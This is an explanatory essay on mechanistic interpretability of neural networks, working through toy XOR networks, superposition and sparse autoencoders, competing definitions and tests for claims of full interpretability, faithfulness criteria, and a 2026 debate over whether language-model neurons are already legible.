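# Operational definitions and tests for claims that neural networks are fully interpretable

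## What there is to explain inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. Its developers choose the network's structure and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers the network multiplies by, adjusting them until the outputs fit the data. The finished network may translate a text very well even though its developers cannot explain how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of what a network computes, if possible one as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch an algorithm.

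Claims that a network is, or soon will be, fully interpretable are about how much of this account exists or could exist. Judging them requires some vocabulary, and a network with two neurons is enough to introduce most of it.

### Units, weights and layers

The building block of a network is the unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as follows. A unit takes a list of numbers x1, x2, …, xn, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant, the bias:

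z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

The unit then applies a fixed non-linear function to z, and the result is its activation on that input. The simplest such function in common use is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After training, the weights and biases stay the same for every input, but the activations change from one input to the next.

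A layer is a set of units that process the same inputs in parallel, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a neuron is one unit in a hidden layer. A network of this kind, with no loops, is called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

### A network with two hidden neurons

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Two hidden neurons and one output follow:

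h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

With only four possible inputs, one can write down everything the network ever does.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). Jurafsky and Martin use nearly the same network as their example, because XOR is the classic simple function that a single unit cannot compute. Suppose a unit outputs 1 whenever w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero. The first row requires b to be zero or less. The two middle rows require w1 + b and w2 + b to be positive, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, is positive too. But then w1 + w2 + b, which is that sum minus b, is also positive, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

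The hidden neurons solve this problem. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, pointed out that the hidden layer would be unnecessary if the input included a third number that was 1 when both of the others were 1, and 0 otherwise. In the network above, h2 is that third number. The non-linear function also matters, though it changes only one entry in the table. When both inputs are 0, the sum inside h2 is −1, and ReLU turns it into 0. Without ReLU, the output would be 2 − x1 − x2, which gives 2 instead of 0 on the first row.

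### Loss and ablation

The loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from the data; lower is better. For the XOR network, a convenient loss is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, averaged over the four inputs. The intact network has a loss of 0. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always splits its prediction evenly between the right word and one other has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

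Ablation means switching off a part of a network to see what changes. Setting h2 to zero on every input changes the outputs to 0, 1, 1, 2, so the network only counts the 1s in its input, and its loss is 1. Setting h1 to zero instead gives outputs of 0, 0, 0, −2 and a loss of 1.5. By this measure, h1 is the more important neuron. However, zero may be an unusual value for a neuron, so another method is to replace its activation with its average, which is 1 for h1 and 0.25 for h2. Holding h1 at its average gives a loss of 0.5, while holding h2 at its average gives 0.75, which makes h2 the more important neuron. An ablation result therefore means little without knowing which replacement value was used.

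### The parts of a language model

The language models discussed in later sections are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer's layout in terms of the residual stream. Each token starts as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, one more multiplication converts this sum into scores for the next token.

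The model alternates between attention layers and MLP blocks. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", a head could carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. Each is a hidden layer like the one in the XOR network but far larger, typically with four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In a language model, "neuron" means a unit in the middle of an MLP block.

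A ReLU neuron never has a negative activation. Many current language models use gated neurons, which pass one weighted sum through a non-linear function and multiply the result by another weighted sum, so their activations can be positive or negative. Quite different inputs may produce positive and negative activations in the same neuron, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) uses the term "neuron pole" for each sign of a neuron's activation. An analysis of poles has up to twice as many things to explain as an analysis of neurons.

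### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers use the word constantly but have had trouble defining it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. "Any function of the input" is too loose, because it makes a mixture of cat and car as good a feature as cat. "Any property that people can understand" is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may represent some chemical structure that nobody has understood yet. They defined a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

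A feature need not have its own neuron. The activations of a layer form a vector with one coordinate per neuron, and a feature may correspond to a direction in that space, such as 0.6 of one neuron and 0.8 of another. If several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. There is still a reason to look at single neurons first. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from all other directions and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. The residual stream has no such special axes, because rotating it and the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged.

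A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A standard example is a neuron in an image model that activates for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make it harder to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) noted in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider one by one.

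According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic neurons exist because a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping the features. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features along almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other only a little.

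Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny model that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the model arranged all five as a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Suppose one feature is present at strength 1. Measured along their own directions, its two neighbours then appear to be present at 0.31 and the other two at −0.81. A ReLU with a small negative bias removes all four false readings. Now suppose two features that are not neighbours are present together. Each measures 0.19, while the absent feature between them measures 0.62 and so appears strongest. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. It also makes single axes useless as labels, because at least four of the five features register on each axis, however the two axes are drawn.

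Superposition would make polysemantic neurons inevitable, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point in its title. Bereska and Gavves list two other possible causes of polysemanticity. The features might be perfectly separate but not line up with the neurons, or noise during training might spread one feature redundantly over several neurons.

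*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a further case, small enough to calculate. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can assign A's token a probability of 1, but for the other texts it must split the probability equally among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits the probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours this polysemantic neuron, even though no features overlap in the way the superposition hypothesis describes.

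### From neurons to learned features

If features really are in superposition, patience with single neurons will not help, because the thing one wants to label is spread over many of them. One way out would be to train networks that have no superposition in the first place. Bricken and colleagues tried this and gave it up, for the reason that the one-neuron example illustrates. They turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second model that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

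x ≈ b + f1(x)·d1 + f2(x)·d2 + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the space of neurons, and each f(x) is the strength of one learned feature on that input. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. The dictionary, which is the list of directions, usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. In the pentagon example, an ideal sparse autoencoder would receive two numbers and return five strengths. Two numbers cannot normally determine five, so this works only because nearly all of the five are zero.

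The formula is only approximate. Whatever the reconstruction misses is still part of the network's computation, but the dictionary leaves it out. Bricken and colleagues also left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact.

Many researchers nevertheless followed them away from neurons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with some thirty authors, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) held that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. Cammarata disputed this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

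### Describing activations and explaining an output

Naming the units, whichever kind one prefers, explains only part of a network. Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. In a large model, a circuit is a small part that researchers single out because it seems to carry out one behaviour. The XOR network is small enough to be a single circuit, with six weights and one nonzero bias.

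Recording the network's hidden activations on all four inputs gives eight numbers. Half of them are zero, and h2 is active on only one input, where h1 is active too. If one weight is changed so that the output is h1 − h2 instead of h1 − 2·h2, the hidden activations and any summary of them stay the same, but the outputs become 0, 1, 1, 1, so the network computes OR. If the output is h2 alone, the network computes AND, with the same hidden activations.

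In the XOR network, h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 is 1 only if both are on, and the output is h1 minus twice h2. This explanation covers what each part computes, from which inputs, and how the results combine. It also lets us predict that setting h2 to zero will change the last output in the table from 0 to 2 and leave the other three unchanged.

Labels for h1 and h2 would not have been enough to explain the network, because "number of inputs on" and "both inputs on" are also accurate labels for them in the OR and AND networks. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues require an account of when a learned feature is active and a matching account of what it does to later layers. Their autoencoder was trained only on activations, with no information about later effects, so they could use those effects to check the features it found.

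Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of interpreting a network into decomposing it, describing its components, and validating the descriptions. For the XOR network, the decomposition is given, and validation means checking the four rows of the truth table. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs alone, so no one can write out its full table of inputs and outputs.

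## What the word "fully" has to specify

Nobody can check an explanation of a language model against every possible input, so anyone who calls such a model fully interpretable must mean something narrower than "we can explain everything it does", but they often don't say what. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) gave an example of this problem in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They started with the sentence "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where a DNN is a deep neural network and a feature-selective neuron is one that responds mainly to one feature. "Foundation" is so vague that no observation could count against the sentence, so they rewrote it three times. The first version predicted only that such neurons exist, which is testable but leaves open whether the network needs them. The second predicted that ablating them would lower the network's accuracy.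 The third predicted that ablating neurons selective for, say, curves would lower accuracy on round objects, and by more for the more selective neurons. It also included a rival hypothesis that if the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, ablating those directions should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

The claim that a network is "fully interpretable" becomes testable once it specifies which units or behaviours the explanation covers, on which inputs, how much error is allowed, who or what has to understand the explanation, and how long it may be.

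### One claim, five ways to fail

Suppose a city council uses a network with 40 hidden neurons to sort messages from residents into "roads" and "other". An engineer studies the network, writes twelve rules on a single page, and announces that the network is fully interpretable. She means that a clerk who follows the rules by hand will reach the network's decision on at least 99 per cent of the 10,000 messages that arrived last year. When clerks apply the rules, they disagree with the network on 60 messages, or 0.6 per cent, so the claim passes.

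Now suppose that 500 of the messages were in Spanish, and that these included 50 of the 60 disagreements. If the engineer had made her claim about Spanish messages alone, the error would have been 10 per cent and the claim would have failed, even though the network and the rules were the same. Changing any of the other four specifications can also make the claim fail.

| What to fix | Version that passes | Version that fails |
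|---|---|---|
| Units or behaviours | The final decision | The role of each of the 40 neurons, which the rules never mention |
| Inputs | All 10,000 messages | The 500 Spanish messages |
| Tolerated error | 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Who must understand | A council clerk | A resident who does not know the street codes in the rules |
| Length | One page | Five rules |

Without the last two rows, every network passes, because a list of all its weights reproduces its output on every input without error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already have this complete knowledge of a network and still do not understand it. They think of an explanation as a kind of compression that helps someone understand. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but explains nothing. Even an explanation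 in simple terms needs a length limit. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a person cannot work through a model made of simple rules if there are too many of them.

A loose error tolerance can also make the claim empty. If the network labels 90 per cent of messages "other", the rule "always answer other" agrees with it 90 per cent of the time.

### Running the model by hand

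The most demanding definition in common use comes from Lipton, who distinguished three levels of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can grasp all of it and work out its output for a given input. It is decomposable if each part, including the inputs and weights, makes sense on its own. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training algorithm. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model automatically has the other two properties.

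Some later authors have changed the meaning of the third level. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to any model whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Every network with published weights seems to qualify, so this standard of full interpretability is easy to meet. A claim of decomposability is much easier to refute, because if the parts are neurons, a single polysemantic neuron disproves it.

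A claim that a model is simulatable is false if people who are given the model and an input cannot produce the output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) adds that they must do so within reasonable error and time, but notes that no standard protocol exists. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output, while *Learning a Formula* used multiple-choice questions.

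Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tried the test on 1,000 people recruited online and paid $3.50 each. Every participant worked with three models: a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions; a logistic regression, which turns one weighted sum into a probability; and a neural network with only three neurons in each hidden layer. The researchers trained the models on invented data so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. The data had two, three or five input numbers. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet covering each multiplication and addition. The researchers then changed one of the input numbers and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Guessing would be right half the time on both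 tasks.

The analysis covered the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and confirmed that they had really tried.

| Model | Ran the model correctly | Predicted the effect of the change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54 per cent in the last row is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People could do the network's arithmetic somewhat better than chance, but they did not learn from it how the network would respond to a small change. The second task therefore seems the better test of understanding. Some participants also needed more than half an hour to run the network once.

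Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations in each calculation. Accuracy fell as the count rose for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two models. The count also depended on the input. One tree took 17 operations on one input and 32 on another, so a person might be able to follow the first calculation but not the second. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or regression in the study was that large, so the failure could be due to size or to something about neural networks. The researchers treated the two tasks as a minimum, meaning that a model is not interpretable if people fail on it, but their success does not establish much.

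By this standard, no large language model will ever be interpretable. If a model multiplies by a billion weights for each token, a person doing one multiplication per second would need almost 32 years to predict a single token. Anyone who claims that such a model is fully interpretable has to mean that people can predict its output using something much shorter than the model.

### Agreement within a tolerance

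Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, made the inputs and the tolerated error part of the definition. They compare two systems, A and B, where A does the understanding (normally a person) and B is the model. On an input x, B is δ-interpretable by A if their outputs are less than δ apart:

dist(fA(x), fB(x)) < δ

Here dist is any measure of distance that suits the outputs. The degree u is the share of inputs on which this holds:

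u = (number of B's inputs on which B is δ-interpretable by A) / (number of all B's inputs)

A coverage figure is close to meaningless without its tolerance. If a person's answers differ from the model's by 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 on five inputs, coverage u is 0.6 with a tolerance δ of 0.1, 0.4 with a δ of 0.03, and 1 with a δ of 0.5.

A more basic difficulty is that two networks nobody understands might give the same output on every input, and by this definition each would understand the other. Pan and Zhang intended the definition for cases where only outputs are visible. When intermediate results are visible too, they require A to have a sequence of steps that matches every step in B to within δ, though A may have extra steps. A model is "completely human-interpretable" if it matches a human process in this way on all inputs, with δ at or near zero.

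The XOR network from the previous section can illustrate the difference. It computes h1, the number of inputs that are on, and h2, which is 1 only if both are on, and outputs h1 − 2·h2. But there is another way to compute XOR with two neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The outputs are again 0, 1, 1, 0, but now the neurons detect "only the first input is on" and "only the second input is on". A person whose only method for XOR is to count the inputs that are on and subtract two if both are on would match the original network at every step, but the new one only in its outputs. Both networks are perfectly interpretable to this person under the output-only definition, but only the original is under the stepwise definition.

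Refuting the stepwise claim would require an input for which the model's steps match no human line of thought. Pan and Zhang conceded that they could not search for one, because there may be infinitely many human lines of thought and nobody can write them down as formulas. For example, people may recognise a handwritten 4 as an angled stroke with a vertical line across it, as a stroke joined to a plus sign, or at a glance with no steps they could report. Pan and Zhang instead trained a network one layer at a time, showed a user how each neuron responded to sample images, and asked whether it stood for a meaningful concept. They froze the neurons the user accepted and retrained the rest. This test is weaker than the definition requires, because the user judges neurons one by one and never checks whether they combine as a person would combine them.

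### Two routes to the same prediction

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) requires a reliable translation of the machine's terms, but does not require the user to think in them. Informally, a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs.

Their example is a thermostat with a wheel, a numerical display and no manual. When the owner turns the wheel to 6, the display goes to 1 and the room becomes too hot. With the wheel at 4, the display reads 2 and the room is comfortable. The owner comes to think of position 6 as high heat and position 4 as medium heat, and can now predict comfort by two routes. One is to find out what the thermostat does at position 4, which is to show a 2, and translate that reading into comfort. The other is to translate position 4 into "medium heat" first and then reason from medium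 heat to comfort. If the two routes always agree, the thermostat is interpretable to this owner. Barbiero and colleagues call the property inference equivariance. With τ for the translation, q for a question put to the machine and q′ for the same question in the user's terms, it is:

τ(q(machine)) = q′(τ(machine))

The idea is closely related to causal abstraction, the theory behind experiments that replace parts of a network with an explanation.

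A single wheel position at which the routes disagree would refute the claim. Confirming it is far harder because it requires checking every state of the system, and a system of n on/off variables has 2ⁿ states. Twenty variables give more than a million. A layer of 512 neurons, like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, has 2⁵¹² states, a 155-digit number, even if we simplify each neuron to on or off. Direct verification is therefore intractable for any network of practical interest, and a test on samples supports the claim only for inputs like those in the sample. Barbiero and colleagues accordingly distinguish global equivariance from local equivariance, which holds only in some regions, as when the owner understands a few wheel positions but not the others.

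They propose two ways to reduce the work. One is to check each step against its immediate neighbours. In the XOR network, that means checking the hidden neurons against the inputs and then the output against the hidden neurons. The other is to redesign the system so that a person faces only a few variables at a time. They imagine a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that shows which. The owner has only one knob to think about, but doesn't know why it was selected. If a neural network controls the light, that network still needs to be interpreted.

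When an explanation goes through a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, the translation has to hold both between the original model and the second model and between the second model and the person. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features may be easy for people to read but still be a poor translation of the network's activations.

### The philosophical definition

The definitions so far depend on what a person can do with a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi focus instead on the explanation itself. For them, an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions: it has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

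A model-level explanation covers only the network. For a language model, that means explaining how it turns text into probabilities for the next token, but not the prompts, sampling methods and tools that surround it in a product. A full explanation of the model inside an AI agent would therefore leave the rest of the agent unexplained.

An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, rather than idealisations that only help people predict its behaviour. For activations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent. To test the last condition, a researcher takes an input that lacks the property, copies information about the property into its activations, and checks whether this makes the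 model more likely to treat the input as having the property.

A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output with no gaps. Correlations do not qualify. The correlation between hot weather and high ice-cream sales, for example, does not describe how a sale comes about. Stating a thing's purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood, or citing a general law is not enough either. The whole explanation must also be falsifiable by experiment.

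On this view, a good explanation has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. The explanation's values for each layer must closely match the network's activations on inputs from a stated distribution. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the right outputs. The explanation "count the inputs that are on, and subtract two if both are" is behaviourally faithful to both XOR networks but explanatorily faithful only to the original, because it predicts the wrong hidden activations for the second network on two of the four inputs. Such a mismatch at any layer refutes the explanation, even if every output is right.

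An account of one small circuit can satisfy all four conditions, so "fully" has to specify the range of behaviours and inputs that the account covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a strong principle of explanatory optimism, roughly that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of neural networks, and a weak version, that humans can understand most of it. They offer no argument for either version and leave the meaning of "most" to future work. Networks might instead depend on alien concepts, which no person could grasp however well someone explained them. A network that relied heavily on such concepts could not be fully interpretable to people, although another machine might still understand it.

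### Interpretability by design

If trained networks are hard to interpret, one can try to build networks that are interpretable from the start. Rudin argued for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objected that an "explanation" of an opaque model is usually a second model meant to replicate most of the first model's behaviour.

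Pinto and Paquette (2025) define the "fully" in the title of *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*. The parameters they extract from the network must have a clear interpretation, capture everything the network has learned about the behaviour in question, and allow explanations that are faithful and intelligible. The behaviour is "gaming the system", which means getting through a tutoring program by guessing or by extracting answers from its hints. The data came from 59 students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 short sequences of their actions, 6.8 per cent of them as gaming.

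The network learns patterns, each of which is a grid of features for three consecutive actions. In one pattern that human experts had written for an earlier model, the student asks for help while looking for the final hint, gives a wrong answer, then gives a similar wrong answer. To make the network's patterns look like this, Pinto and Paquette added four penalties to the loss. These push every weight towards 0 or 1, discourage patterns with many features per action, allow at most one type of submission per action, and rule out combinations that cannot occur in the data. They also replaced the usual final layer, which would have had learned weights, with a fixed matching rule. The network classifies the student's actions as gaming if and only if they contain all the features of at least one pattern.

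The matching rule guarantees that the patterns account for every decision the finished network makes, because the network has no learned weights outside them. The penalties guarantee less. One was meant to keep patterns short, but the learned patterns averaged 12 active features, compared with about 5 in the experts' patterns.

After training, Pinto and Paquette removed duplicate and redundant patterns, which left 210, and kept the best 132. They measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which scores agreement with the expert's labels so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.319 on new data, while the earlier model, with 13 expert patterns, had scored 0.330. The network did not rediscover any of those 13 patterns.

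They had not yet tested whether anyone could understand the result, though they planned to ask people to predict the network's output and to say how an input would have to change to alter it. The title is therefore justified for the units (all the learned weights), the inputs (any sequence of five actions) and the error (almost none). It is unproven for the audience, and there was no limit on length. A teacher who wanted to know the whole network would have to learn 132 patterns with about 1,600 conditions in total. The method also began with features that experts had crafted by hand, such as whether an answer resembles the previous one. A language model starts from raw text, and nobody has a list of the features it would need.

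### Can faithfulness have one definition?

Most of these definitions rely on faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the network does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that common measures of faithfulness can contradict one another. The paper covered explanations that assign an importance to each input feature or pick out the features that mattered.

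In their example, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importances to the features, and each is evaluated on three published criteria. The first measures the squared error between the stated importances and the actual drops. The second measures how much of the score is lost when only the explanation's two top-ranked features are kept, and the third measures the loss when those two are removed.

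| Importances in the explanation | Squared error (lower is better) | Loss if only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss if the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, but the two features it ranks highest are worth only 1 point out of 20 on their own, because the features work in combination.

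Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is one concept that requires several choices before it can be measured: what the explanation claims, which changed inputs to compare, and how to combine the results into a score. A list of important features is too ambiguous to judge for accuracy, because it could mean that the output depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. In their view, these choices depend on what the explanation is for.

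Shanklin and colleagues used loan refusals to test whether the purpose of an explanation settles how to produce it. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed selecting them by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant and dividing the difference in risk score among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method gives 2 points each to the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But an applicant who corrected either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. If the purpose is to help applicants find errors or improve their chances, the notice lists the wrong reasons. Ranking factors by the effect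 of changing each one alone can also fail. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues found that purpose could settle some choices, such as using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but not how to treat combinations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations of a trained network have a fact to match, namely the particular steps the network goes through. They call the ideal account of those steps the network's ur-explanation and argue that each network has only one, which others dispute. The two XOR networks support at least part of this view. Whether a hidden neuron responds to "both inputs on" does not depend on anyone's purpose, and an explanation that gets it wrong is wrong for every reader. The results of Shanklin and colleagues do not count against this, because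 their criteria compare only inputs and outputs. A mechanistic explanation includes more claims about the inside of the network, so it leaves less to specify.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation still depends on the reader's concepts and aims. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Suppose training had left one of the weights into h1 in the original XOR network at 0.98 instead of 1. "h1 counts the inputs that are on" would then be off by at most 0.02, and for most purposes it would be a good explanation. But with both inputs on, the output would be −0.02 instead of the predicted 0, so an engineer who relied on the explanation to guarantee that the output is never negative would be wrong.

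## The 2026 claim that language models are already legible

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, submitted *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords inquiry. People who want safety rules for AI often point out that nobody can see how a model reaches its conclusions. The firm replied that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It didn't name the advancements or suggest a way to test the claim. One of the best-known interpretability results of that year, by Bricken and colleagues, covered a single layer of 512 neurons.

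The same paragraph appeared in a letter to President Biden signed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the firm's founders, among others. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter. He and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, admitted that the claim was false.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his co-authors on *Zoom In* had misread their evidence. *Zoom In*, published in 2020, had persuaded many researchers that single neurons were hopelessly mixed up.

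### What the 90 per cent counts

The main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with about 33 billion parameters. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

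Earlier audits found much less legibility. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools, the standard for passing and the unit being audited have all changed. For example, a neuron that responds to ships when its activation is positive and to recipes when it is negative would fail an audit of neurons, but would count as two passes in an audit that scores each pole separately.

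Cammarata's long note on the 90 per cent figure is mostly about thresholds. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds most strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The lower an auditor sets the activation threshold, the more functions a neuron seems to have.

The choice of activation cutoff can change how many jobs an auditor finds for a neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens about the Titanic and 2 on 900 tokens about other steamships. An auditor who looks only at activations above half the maximum finds one job, while an auditor who goes down to a tenth of the maximum finds two related ones. Percentile cutoffs have the same problem, since the top 10 per cent of these activations are all about the Titanic, but four fifths of the top 50 per cent are about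 other ships. Cammarata is somewhat against setting one standard for all neurons, because he thinks each neuron's natural range should be trusted. That may be sensible for studying a single neuron, but it makes the overall percentage hard for another team to reproduce.

It is also hard to decide what counts as "one thing". If a neuron responds to closely related idioms in two languages, an auditor could count one job or two. The tools can also make related jobs look unrelated. In many of the cases where the Titanic neuron seemed to be doing an unrelated job, it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool didn't show this because it used only the text before each token.

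*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an even clearer case by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if judged only by these inputs, but the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is a share of cases, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 2 to 4 per cent of poles.

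Cammarata does not think the exact figure matters much, and he included one partly because early reviewers felt lost without it. For him the important question is why several things share a neuron. In the small samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. A neuron can have several functions and still pass this test, as long as those functions are related.

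### The cat, the car and the letter V

Much of the argument rests on InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that researchers used to try out many of the first interpretability methods. Popular introductions such as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* have used its most famous neuron, the cat-and-car neuron (number 55 in layer 4e), to explain polysemanticity. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape.

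Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article on the essay, describes how the mistake came about. Researchers used to study a neuron by adjusting the pixels of a synthetic image to maximise the neuron's activation. The training photographs included many cats and dogs, so this procedure tended to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron was mainly responding to something else. Cammarata's team instead kept the synthetic images close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for whatever suppressed the neuron most. They found that pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activated one neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

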